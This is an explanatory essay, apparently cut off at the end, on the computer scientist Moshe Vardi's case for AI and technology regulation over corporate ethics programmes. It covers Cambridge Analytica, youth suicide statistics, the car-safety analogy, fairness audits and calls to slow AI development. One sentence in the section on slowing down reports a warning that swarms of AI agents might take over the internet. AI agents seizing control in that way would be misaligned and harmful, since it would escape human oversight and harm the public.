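# Moshe Vardi on AI Regulation and Technology Policy

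## Who Moshe Vardi is and the debate he joined

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, Texas. His technical work is in logic and artificial intelligence, and for about a decade he edited *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for the whole computing profession. He is also one of the profession's more persistent critics. Since the late 2010s he has argued that governments should pass laws to address the harms of computing and AI, and that corporate ethics programmes cannot substitute for those laws.

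The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is the main international society of computing professionals and researchers. It gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in the field, and has policy committees and a Code of Ethics. In his 2023 paper *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi calls it the leading professional society in computing.

Vardi became editor of the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, after taking part in a policy debate about offshoring. Around 2004, after the dot-com crash, American computer scientists were worrying that companies would send programming work abroad. Vardi voiced his opinions, and John White, then the ACM's chief executive, asked him to co-sponsor a study, which came out in 2006. White then asked him to take over the magazine, as Vardi recalls in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview published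 there. He became editor-in-chief in 2008, widened the magazine's coverage to include computing's place in society, and stepped down in 2017 to become a senior editor. He still writes for it regularly.

A column there reaches the people who write software and the people who teach them. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi questioned whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech. One of the readers who wrote back to disagree had just moved to Meta after 17 years at Google. Fudzilla, a technology news site, also covered the column in *Big Tech ethics under scrutiny* (2024).

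### From Watson to the social effects of AI

Vardi dates his worry about AI to February 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two great champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He told Barbara Steffen in *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, a 2025 interview, that the win surprised him in a way that IBM's earlier victory at chess had not. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would become chess champion, so the field had been waiting for decades when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas Watson's win came without such long notice. Vardi concluded that AI might be closer than he had thought, and the longer he considered what would follow, the more concerned he grew. He now describes himself as "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

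Ford (2011) reacted similarly. In the week of the contest, *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* asked whether computers would soon compete with people for knowledge-based jobs. Vardi also took up the subject of work early, asking in a February 2015 column whether information technology was destroying the middle class. He has relied on a 2014 paper by the economist David Autor, whose data showed jobs growing at the top and bottom of the skill range and shrinking in the middle, in the United States and in 16 European Union countries.

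Vardi told Communications of the ACM that after one talk on automation, a listener advised him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding. He later linked his argument about jobs to one about social media. In the same interview, he said that automation had already divided society into winners and losers, and "into this polarized society, we threw the gasoline of social media".

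### The Techlash and Cambridge Analytica

Public opinion of large technology companies soured around 2017, and the press called the change the Techlash. Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) defines the word as a strong and widespread negative reaction to these companies' growing power and influence, and traces it to an *Economist* headline of November 2013. In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan, writing about why Americans own so many guns, called Silicon Valley executives "moral Martians", a phrase Vardi has quoted ever since. In January 2018 the financier George Soros told the World Economic Forum that Facebook and Google were a menace, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, compared technology to tobacco. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

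The change shows up in polling. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*, 71% of Americans in 2015 thought that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019 that share had fallen to 50%, while the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17% to 33%. Supporters of both parties moved by similar amounts. But more Americans still saw these companies' effect as positive than negative, which was not true of large corporations in general, so "backlash" slightly overstates the change.

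The Facebook–Cambridge Analytica affair, which broke in March 2018, did more than any other event to fix the Techlash in people's minds. Cambridge Analytica was a data-analysis company that offered voter profiling and targeted advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, described how the company got its data in a July 2019 complaint (FTC, 2019). A developer named Aleksandr Kogan paid Facebook users a small fee to fill in a personality survey inside an app. Almost half of them at first refused to share their Facebook profile information. The app then began to promise that it would not download their names or other identifying information, but it took their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles, along with their gender, birthdate, location and list of friends.

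It also took data about those friends, who had never seen the survey. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would close off friends' data to apps, but it gave existing apps another year, and Kogan repurposed one he already had. He and Cambridge Analytica used the data to train an algorithm that scored the personality of each user and friend. They matched the scores to American voter records, and the company used the result in the services it sold.

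Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States used the app. Through them it reached 50 to 65 million of their friends, more than 200 per user, who had not agreed to anything. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reported that Facebook's own estimate was as high as 87 million. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and did not answer the FTC's complaint. National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains that this allowed the agency to take the facts as alleged. The FTC's charges concerned how the company obtained the data and did not depend on whether the profiling changed anyone's vote.

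Facebook's own legal troubles have lasted much longer. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against it for breaking a 2012 privacy order, then the largest ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the penalty equaled a little over a month's revenue. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had agreed in August 2026 to pay 46 states and two territories to drop their claims over the Cambridge Analytica affair. On October 21, 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found in September that it had misled users about the privacy of their data, according to Axios' *Meta hit with $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users* (2026). The jury found 43 million violations,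 and Meta plans to appeal, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*.

In both the FTC case and the New Mexico jury trial, the offence was deception. Vardi writes mostly about a different matter, the business of gathering personal data to sell advertising, which the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism in 2014. A company gives away a service, records what people do with it, and charges advertisers for the chance to reach the people most likely to respond. Facebook is the obvious example, since targeted advertising brought in most of that $55.8 billion.

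In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Vardi drew "a direct line" from this business model to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The connection is less direct than that, because Kogan got his data through access that Facebook gave to app developers, not through its advertising system. The business model and the scandal are connected through Facebook's incentives. Facebook earned its money from what people shared, so it had reason to keep them sharing, and the FTC alleged that when developers broke the rules, Facebook's response often depended on whether it was profiting from them.

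### The ethics response

Many commentators concluded that computing lacked ethics. *The Boston Globe* said in March 2018 that computer science faced an ethics crisis and that Cambridge Analytica proved it. *Ethics Washing in AI*, a set of lecture slides (Vardi, 2022), collects headlines from that time. *The New York Times* had reported on new ethics teaching at Harvard, Stanford and other universities in February 2018, a month before the scandal broke. In October it reported on the idea of companies appointing chief ethics officers. In January 2019 Facebook put $7.5 million into an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. That March, Vardi described in The Conversation "a massive rush" to hire ethics officers, rewrite professional codes and teach ethics to students.

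In the early 1990s, according to an essay in How We Get To Next, a project funded by the National Science Foundation recommended building ethics into the core of computer science courses. *Communications* published the recommendations, and in the next issue the head of a computer science department objected that "discussing the social and ethical impact of computing is not doing computer science". Vardi clearly disagrees with that objection, since he helped design a course at Rice on computing, ethics and society, and he teaches it. Instead of taking a final exam, students write an essay about their own response to professional responsibility, and he says that some of these essays are very moving. In 2019 he questioned whether the industry's problem was a lack of ethics, and whether more ethics would fix it.

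Some of these measures were forms of industry self-governance, in which companies set and police their own rules through ethics boards, published principles or voluntary commitments. Google, for example, set up an outside board to advise it on AI ethics, though nothing obliged it to do so. The board "quickly disintegrated", as Phenomenal World (2019) noted that August.

Some of this activity has a harsher name, ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Vardi takes the idea from Ben Wagner, who wrote in 2018 that much of the debate about ethics seemed to offer an easy alternative to government regulation. One of Vardi's examples is the Munich institute. When Facebook announced its gift, it said the responsible use of AI was "foundational to everything we do", while, in Vardi's account, it used AI to target advertisements and keep people on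 the site for as long as possible. The contrast is real, but ethics washing is an accusation about motive, and a donation to a university is weak evidence of motive. Two months after the gift, Mark Zuckerberg called in *The Washington Post* for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability. He may have been sincere, or he may have been trying to shape the rules early.

Instead of self-governance, Vardi wants public policy, by which he means binding laws and regulations that governments make. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is an example from the same months. A company that handles Europeans' personal data has to follow it whether or not its managers agree with it. According to a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Both ethics & legislation are needed to address risks associated with AI*,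 ethics can supply the blueprints for good technology, but only law has the coercive power of the state behind it.

Vardi believes laws should serve the public good, which he defines in the interview with Steffen as "the collective good of all of us". His most pressing example is the climate, which everyone depends on and no one can protect alone. He regards its present condition as a market failure. He applies the same standard to technology, treating innovation as a means to human welfare. He admits that the phrase "public good" settles very little by itself. Nobody opposes the public good, he says, but people disagree about the details, so societies need democratic institutions to decide what it requires.

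Since January 2019, Vardi has argued that if society objects to what technology companies do, the remedy is law, because a company will not give up a legal and very profitable business over ethical qualms. He thinks ethics should inform the law but cannot replace it. In late 2024 he still held that view but took back part of his earlier argument. He now believes that computing also has an ethics crisis, because most people who work for Big Tech do not seem to be asking themselves whether their work serves the public good.

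## Why Vardi prefers law to industry self-governance

Vardi's case for law rests on four premises: computing does serious harm; companies will not give up a legal and profitable business for ethical reasons; ethics cannot be enforced until it becomes law; and regulation works, as he thinks the history of the car shows. He made most of this argument in his January 2019 column, then made the case to a general audience two months later in *Cars are regulated for safety* (Vardi, 2019). His 2022 slides on ethics washing are the fullest version.

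### Computing and youth suicide

In 2019 Vardi mostly took the harm for granted, mentioning Cambridge Analytica and damage to democracy. His gravest example appears in his 2022 slides, which reproduce figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was stable from 2000 to 2007 and then rose 56% by 2017. Among children aged 10 to 14 it nearly tripled. Vardi put two dates beneath these figures: June 2007, when Apple released the iPhone, and July 2008, when Facebook released its iPhone app.

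Vardi has since sounded surer of the connection. In a January 2024 column, *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, he gave the same two dates and asked "Coincidence?", but allowed that several factors may have contributed. In the 2025 interview with Steffen, he called the combination of smartphones and social media "the only credible explanation" for the rising suicide rate among children.

For the youngest group, the timing fits fairly well. Curtin and Garnett (2023), in *Suicide and Homicide Death Rates Among Youth and Young Adults Aged 10–24*, found that the suicide rate for ages 10 to 14 fell from 1.3 deaths per 100,000 in 2001 to 0.9 in 2007, then climbed to 2.9 in 2018. But the largest one-year jump, 30%, came between 2008 and 2009, when the iPhone was about two years old and few children that age can have owned one. Among people aged 20 to 24, the rate rose from 2001 onward, so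 something was pushing it up before smartphones existed. It rose faster after 2012, by about 4% a year instead of 1%.

The rate then fell in all three age groups between 2021 and 2024, according to The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*. Suicide attempts among teenagers also fell, from 3.6% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2024, according to MindSite News' *Suicidal Thinking Is Falling Among Teens And Youth, New Federal Report Shows* (2025). Young people did not give up their phones in those years, which counts against phones being the only cause. This evidence is weaker for girls, because deaths fell mostly among boys and young men, and the rate for girls did not change significantly.

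There are other possible causes. Firearms account for more than half of youth suicides in The Jed Foundation's analysis, and experts whom Newsday consulted about suicide at all ages also named depression and the shortage of mental health care. None of these figures can establish the cause, because death records show when suicides rose and in which groups, but not what the people who died had been doing online. Social media may well have contributed, but "the only credible explanation" is too strong, and Vardi's 2024 wording fit the evidence better.

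Vardi's argument for regulation does not depend on a link between social media and suicide. Facebook's internal documents, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021, contain the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", and Vardi quotes another in which Facebook conceded that harmful content could go viral before the company caught it. Uncertainty about the causes of suicide still matters when writing a law, because a rule about social media will prevent few suicides if the main causes are guns and lack of treatment.

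Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, objects that none of the harms in the 2024 column is unique to computing, since the mass media spread hate and misinformation just as efficiently. He may be right, but this is a weak argument against regulation because governments regulate broadcasters too.

### A legal and profitable business

Vardi thinks it unreasonable to ask a for-profit corporation to pass up money it can legally make. In the slides, he imagines sending Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, to an "ethics boot-camp" and asks whether they would then give up targeted advertising. By his figure, Google was making almost $150 billion from advertising, and he plainly expects the answer to be no. In January 2019 he called it misguided even to criticize such business models as unethical. By March he said he did find surveillance capitalism unethical, but that the real problem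 was that it was legal.

For evidence from inside a company, Vardi points to Google's treatment of its own ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper, not yet published, on the risks and biases of large language models. Vardi writes in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* that managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all its Google authors. She left in December 2020, in what Vardi calls a dismissal, and Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. An ACM conference on fairness and accountability then suspended Google's sponsorship.

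Vardi blames the episode on the strain between an unethical business model and a façade of ethical behavior. The paper was about language models, not advertising, so the episode is only indirect evidence about the business model. It is better evidence that a company can get rid of the critics it employs. The slides also contain a small counterexample, in which a company promised to give up a legal practice. In March 2021 Google, citing privacy concerns, said it would not use technologies that track individuals across multiple websites, though it kept its advertising business.

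Vardi argues that customers cannot see what they give in exchange for free online services, which makes it harder for them to force a bigger change by going elsewhere. In a July 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, he traced the problem to the early internet's belief that information should be free. Companies that could not charge readers sold advertising instead. Advertisers add the cost to the price of their goods, so people pay for a search engine when they buy shoes, which Vardi calls an "invisible tax". They also give up their personal data. In an ordinary market, buyers compare posted prices, which reveals what a thing is worth to people. A free service has no posted price, so users cannot shop around for a cheaper one or tell whether the exchange is fair. Vardi also cites a Pew survey in which 74% of American Facebook users did not know that the company kept a list of their traits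 and interests.

The column annoyed several readers. Henry Lieberman and Christopher Fry pointed out that early networks such as CompuServe had charged fees and never won a mass audience. George Rappolt argued that information services are "network goods", which become more valuable to each user as more people join. If a service charges, some people stay away, which makes it worth less to everyone else, so more of them leave. On this view, advertising won because of market forces, not hippies. Vardi replied that this market arose only because advertising was the one way to make money from free information.

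Rappolt's point is a good reason to doubt that paid services would be better, but it does not address the hidden price of free ones. The journalist John Markoff noted that Google and Facebook had simply copied what radio and television pioneered more than half a century earlier. That is true of the advertising but much less true of the personal data. Andrew Chien, then the magazine's editor-in-chief, came closest to agreeing with Vardi. He wrote that Google had looked for another business model for nearly four years and found none to match advertising, and he suggested that perhaps only government regulation could be more powerful than such business forces.

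### Law and the sea of ethics

Vardi uses the trade in human organs to show how ethics and law fit together. Americans ban it partly because they find it repugnant to profit from life itself, but laws enforce the ban, which an ethics debate could not do. Vardi quotes Chief Justice Earl Warren: "In civilized life, law floats in a sea of ethics." In the slides, he says more bluntly that law, unlike ethics, is institutionalized, and that without laws ethics is a subject for philosophy books.

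This is why he distrusts corporate ethics programmes. In the abstract for a talk, Vardi (2021) illustrated ethics washing with the example of a company that promotes "AI for good" while selling surveillance technology, and added, "Talk is cheap". Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, likewise calls the principles that companies and governments have published "toothless", because breaking them has no consequences.

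The organ example supports Vardi's argument less than it seems to, because a ban on selling kidneys rests on broad revulsion. In the Pew survey that he cites, 51% of Facebook users were uncomfortable with the company's list of their interests, but discomfort is much weaker than revulsion, and most of them presumably kept using Facebook. Vardi has shown that law is the right remedy if society finds the business model offensive, but legislatures have to find out whether it does.

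Ethics also has somewhat more power than Vardi suggests. The conference that suspended Google's sponsorship enforced its own standard without any statute. Laws also need people who want them enough to vote for them, and if law floats in a sea of ethics, a society that stops arguing about ethics will have trouble passing the laws Vardi wants. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Vardi partly agrees. He told Steffen that people can blame Big Tech for what smartphones have done to children, but that "ultimately, we as a society have allowed this to happen". He later went further and accepted that computing has an ethics crisis as well.

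### The car analogy

Ford began making the Model T, the first mass-produced car, in 1908. Car crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but the American death rate per mile has been falling for over a century. Vardi attributes this decline to public policy. Governments improved the roads, outlawed drunk driving, and required driving tests, safety features and insurance, rather than sending drivers to ethics classes.

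The fall is real and very large. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's official series, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths on US roads | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 751 | 40.59 |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.35 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 3.25 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
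| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

It is harder to say how much of this is due to law. The first federal safety standards for vehicles took effect in 1968, and by 1967 the rate had already fallen 87% from its 1908 level. It fell by about 3.4% a year before the standards and by about 2.6% a year afterwards. Law may still have helped before 1968, through licensing and traffic rules, and governments built the roads. But brakes, tires and steering were improving too, and PBS credits them alongside seat belts and better highway design. The choice of measure also matters. Per head of population, road deaths were about as common in 1997 as in 1921, because Americans drove so much more.

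Some evidence points the other way. The rate rose slowly in the early 1960s, then fell to 3.25 within a decade after the federal standards took effect. Like the iPhone dates, this is only evidence from timing and calls for the same caution.

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) give a more direct estimate in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They added up the effects of the safety technologies covered by federal vehicle standards from 1968 to 2019, and put the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value of lost quality of life, and the costs at a little over $1 trillion. They attributed 63% of the net benefits, or roughly $10 trillion, to the rules and the rest to what carmakers did voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards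 with the whole $17.3 trillion and more than 860,000 prevented deaths, which is too generous to the agency. Even the smaller share is a very good return, though NHTSA is not a neutral judge of its own rules.

Safer vehicles explain only part of the fall in the death rate. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one in the late 1950s. That reduction alone would have cut the 1958 rate of 5.32 deaths per 100 million miles to about 2.3. The actual rate in 2012 was 1.14, so changes in roads, drivers, medical care and other things, some of them made by law and some not, must have roughly halved it again.

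So regulation did work for cars, though other factors helped, and it may not work as well for software. A crash has a time, a place and a number of victims, so regulators can count deaths before and after a rule. The harms of social media are more diffuse, and it is hard to agree on their cause, as the dispute over suicide shows. Cars also take years to design, whereas a company can change its software overnight. Finally, a seat belt adds only a little to the price of a car, while a ban on targeted advertising would remove most of Facebook's revenue, so Facebook would fight such a law much harder than Ford had reason to fight seat belts.

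Vardi's comparison with drivers is also slightly off. The ethics courses he doubts are for people who build technology, so the proper parallel is ethics training for car engineers. In Simons and colleagues' estimate, carmakers produced over a third of the net benefits without a rule forcing them to, which is more than Vardi's account of corporate motives would suggest, though some may have expected a rule or found that safety sold cars. Aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries, yet, as Vardi told Steffen, Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX and hundreds of people died. The slogan on his slides, "NOT: ethics training for drivers!", fits this record less well than his March 2019 article, which asks for regulation in addition to ethics education and market competition.

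### Regulation and innovation

Vardi says the computing industry has fought off regulation for decades with the mantra "regulation stifles innovation". His usual example is an easily criticized 2018 *Wired* headline, which warned that the securities regulator's case against Elon Musk would chill innovation.

A better version of the objection is that regulators will tend to count the harm from existing products and miss the loss of products that a rule stopped someone from building, because nobody can see those. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, so a rule aimed at Google may protect it from competitors. And hardly anyone knows beforehand which inventions will matter. Vardi's own recollections support this. He told Steffen that a year before ChatGPT appeared he would not have guessed it was so close. He also expected a COVID vaccine to take five years,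 and credits mRNA technology and the internet with saving the world from something much worse. If a cautious rule had held back either technology in the 1990s, more people would have died in 2020, and nobody would have known to blame the rule.

Vardi accepts that regulation chills innovation. In January 2019 he called this "the whole point" of regulation, because the public wants less of some kinds of innovation. In March he said, more moderately, that it was one purpose. Regulation also encourages other kinds of innovation, and he gives car safety and fuel efficiency as examples. The mRNA COVID-19 vaccines are arguably a better example, since they arrived within a year even though governments require vaccines to go through clinical trials and official review.

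His reply doesn't address how a regulator could recognize bad innovations early enough to chill only those, and Vardi admits that people often notice the damage only after it has happened. He proposes slowing down to discuss the risks first, which would delay good inventions along with bad ones. He partly concedes the problem, writing in 2019 that regulation "can be a blunt instrument" and that careless regulation can chill innovation in unpredictable ways. The slides add that smart regulation is hard and needs good governance.

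Vardi concluded in 2019 that public policy is still "better than anarchy". Anarchy is too easy a comparison, because technology companies already have to obey general laws against fraud and deception, under which the FTC penalized Facebook. The choice is between relying on those laws alone and adding others written for computing, and the case for each new law depends on its details.

### The balance between market and state

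Vardi does not oppose markets. In the 2018 column he ranked them among the greatest inventions of human civilization, and he compared the free internet to communism, calling it the second major attempt to build an economy without markets. He objects to surveillance capitalism partly because he considers it a bad market.

Vardi is also wary of the state. He told Steffen that communism tried to steer society in a collectively chosen direction and was a disaster, because such tight control requires enormous coercion. He cites an estimate of 100 million deaths from the Soviet and Chinese revolutions together. He concludes that people should be "very modest" about directing history, and should instead look at where technology is heading, identify the risks and write forward-looking laws.

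But he thinks the United States and Britain then went too far the other way, into what some call market fundamentalism, and he blames it for their deep polarization. He also blames social media, and does not say how much of the polarization each one caused. He wants a better balance between market and state but offers no formula for finding it. He compares the problem to raising children, who may get themselves killed if they have complete freedom but never learn to make decisions if they have too much discipline.

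## The rules Vardi proposes, and how Europe and the United States compare

Vardi's first proposals, in his March 2019 article on cars, were modest. He preferred to start with simple rules that most people would accept rather than the ambitious plans that some members of Congress had for information warfare, competition and AI. Federal regulators could require software companies to write their terms in plain language. Companies could be required to disclose data breaches quickly to officials and the public. Courts could be barred from using an automated decision system until an independent audit had shown it to be fair and unbiased.

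### Plain terms and data breaches

Vardi's model for plain terms is the "plain English rule" of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Since 1998 the rule has required companies to write the main parts of a prospectus in short sentences and everyday words. Software licenses could be written the same way, but a clear license mostly helps people who can refuse it. Vardi later explained to Steffen why people often can't. He kept his flip phone as long as he could, but gave it up because even confirming a doctor's appointment often means clicking on a link. In the same interview he complained that industries escape regulation by presenting problems of the whole society as matters of personal choice, as with plastic recycling. A plain-language rule also relies on personal choice, so by his own later reasoning it is the weakest of the three proposals. It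 would still help journalists and regulators, who can read the terms on everyone else's behalf.

By 2018 every US state had a law requiring companies to notify people of data breaches, but the country lacked a national rule with a short deadline. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a serious breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Vardi hoped that a disclosure rule would push firms to get better at preventing and detecting intrusions. It might, but a company that has to report every breach it finds also has a reason not to look hard. Such a rule would also have done little about Cambridge Analytica, which didn't involve a break-in at Facebook.

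### Fluffy and the parole board

In his 2022 slides, Vardi uses the example of a dog to argue for regulating court software. The dog, Fluffy, can detect which prisoners are likely to reoffend. Someone has tested Fluffy's accuracy, but Fluffy is a "black box" and gives no explanations. Vardi asks whether you would let Fluffy make parole decisions, and whether you should give Fluffy ethics training.

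The ethics training is a joke, much like ethics classes for drivers. The parole question is harder than it looks, because American courts already rely on dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's record in training or certification can be enough to justify searching a car when the dog alerts. But the police can check the alert by searching the car. A parole board that keeps someone in prison on Fluffy's advice never learns whether that person would have reoffended, so the only mistakes it can discover are the ones it makes by releasing people.

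The Fluffy example also shows a gap in Vardi's 2019 proposal. Even if an auditor found Fluffy perfectly fair, a prisoner would still have nothing to argue against. Vardi told Steffen that people really need a justification for a recommendation, not an explanation of it. A rule that fit his example would therefore require the system's users to pass an audit and also to give grounds that a prisoner could contest.

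One problem with the audit is that "fair" can mean different things. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that a program for predicting crime was biased against Black defendants, who were more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk score and then not reoffend. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows.

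| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the program flags 60% of those who reoffend. But people in Group A who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in the other group. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a useful program that wrongly flags anyone cannot match all three rates across the groups. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness the audit should test, and Vardi doesn't say which he would choose.

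New York City has tried a rule similar to Vardi's audit proposal, but for hiring rather than courts. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, so a missing report may be legal. An audit requirement needs a clear scope and someone to check compliance, or companies can mostly ignore it.

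### Is Big Tech too big?

In 2019 Vardi hoped that these easy rules would pave the way for a discussion of whether and how to regulate the size of technology companies. By 2022 he was calling this "The Big Question" in his slides. He put Big Tech's market value at about $10 trillion, at least a third of the S&P 500, and asked whether Facebook should have to spin off Instagram and WhatsApp, but the slides contain no answer. The FTC had sued for that remedy in 2020. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency because it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly now that people also spend their time on TikTok and YouTube.

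Vardi's concern about corporate size is as much political as economic. In Shapira's 2026 podcast debate, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Vardi said that large corporations are already superintelligent beings that maximize profit and are very close to power, and that nobody has found a way to restrain them. Antitrust law mostly targets market power, so a company could win its case and still be too big in Vardi's sense. A breakup also wouldn't change the business model. An independent Instagram would still sell targeted advertising and might compete harder for personal data.

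### Slowing down

Vardi wanted much more by the time he talked to Steffen. He gave the interview about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the text was revised before it appeared in 2025. His vision for AI is to "slow down". He wants people to discuss a product's benefits, risks and consequences before it arrives. Apple introduced the iPhone, and parents gave smartphones to children, without that discussion. He also wants forward-looking laws, and complains that the legal system starts to address liability only after the technology has moved ahead of the law. If governments create an AI agency, he says, it should employ lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because technologists don't understand enough about society and people who think about society find technology "a bit of a black box".

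Vardi cites nuclear technology as his precedent, saying that people recognized its dangers immediately and regulated it. That is roughly right for the United States, where Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. But the government already owned nuclear technology, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, while anyone can copy an AI model once it is public. International control came much more slowly, since the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968. The precedent also weakens his case on liability, because in 1957 Congress limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, as they were reluctant to build power plants without a limit.

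In a more careful version of the comparison, Vardi told Shapira that treaties and systems that require two people to launch a missile have reduced the risk of nuclear war without eliminating it. He expects people to build similar protections around AI.

Some people in the AI industry have since supported slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026). The employees' letter fits Vardi's view of corporate incentives. They think their own companies are moving too fast, but they turned to the government, presumably because a company that slows down alone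 would fall behind its competitors.

It is hard to tell what Vardi would have a government do. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. That threshold is debatable, but it is specific. Vardi doesn't say what level of capability or computing power would trigger a delay, how long it would last, who would order it, or what would happen to a company that carried on. "Risky innovation" could cover a new chatbot, a self-driving truck or a vaccine.

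At a symposium described in the University of Utah's *Artificial intelligence requires regulation. Now*, Vardi said that the problem would be agreeing on methods of regulation and implementing them over time. He has said little more about those methods since. In his August 2025 column in *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), he asks whether AI will destroy the Web and ends with ChatGPT's answer that AI could erode the Web's value unless "regulated and used responsibly".

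The pause letter also calls for AI regulators, audits and liability for harm, all of which Vardi favors in some form, but that doesn't show that he wants a six-month pause. He did sign a different open letter, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though he told Shapira that he puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at under 1%. He signed because he objects to a system driven by profit, with "no regulation, no liability", and wants society to have some control. He is more afraid of mass unemployment and the politics that would follow. He says we are not doomed but "we are screwed", and gives that about a 50% chance.

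Forward-looking laws also depend on forecasts, and Vardi's have not all been accurate. In October 2026 he told Avi Blizovsky of the Israeli science site Hayadan that he had once expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI and mathematicians among the last. But self-driving cars have spread more slowly than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical fields are asking what will be left for them to do. A law based on his old forecast would have protected the wrong people first. Liability law depends less on forecasts because it can make a company pay for harm that nobody predicted. For that reason it may be the most useful of his broader proposals, but he hasn't said whether a company should pay for all the harm its AI causes or only for harm due to carelessness.

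### Profit, cancer and data centers

In the same interview, Blizovsky (2026) reports, Vardi distinguished a company's incentive to increase its profits from a society's decision about which goals deserve investment. He gave the example of cancer, which he would vote for curing "with twenty fingers", though he did not predict that AI will cure it. He would like to see a serious effort at such problems, as long as people could justify the expense and environmental harm.

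Regulation can stop a company from selling something harmful, but it can't make the company look for a cancer drug. A government would have to spend money on public research or prizes to encourage that, and Vardi proposes no such programme in the interview. The contrast with profit is also overstated for cancer, since whoever cures a common cancer will become very rich. It holds better for diseases that mainly affect poor people, because companies can earn much less from treating them.

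Vardi sees the backlash against technology companies most clearly in residents' opposition to data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI. He says the opposition crosses party lines in the United States. Residents are being asked to accept noise, construction and pressure on the power supply near their homes in return for benefits that are distant and general. He would like developers to work on models that need less energy instead of only building more data centers.

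A town council can refuse a data center, which gives residents more say than they have over almost anything else in AI. This control is crude, though, because the council decides the computers' location but not their use, and the company can try another town. Also, not everyone wants less AI. Vardi recalled a conference where participants from poorer countries worried about lack of access to AI, while those from richer countries worried about using it too much. Slowing down would affect these two groups differently, and he does not say how to weigh their concerns.

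### Technology or impact

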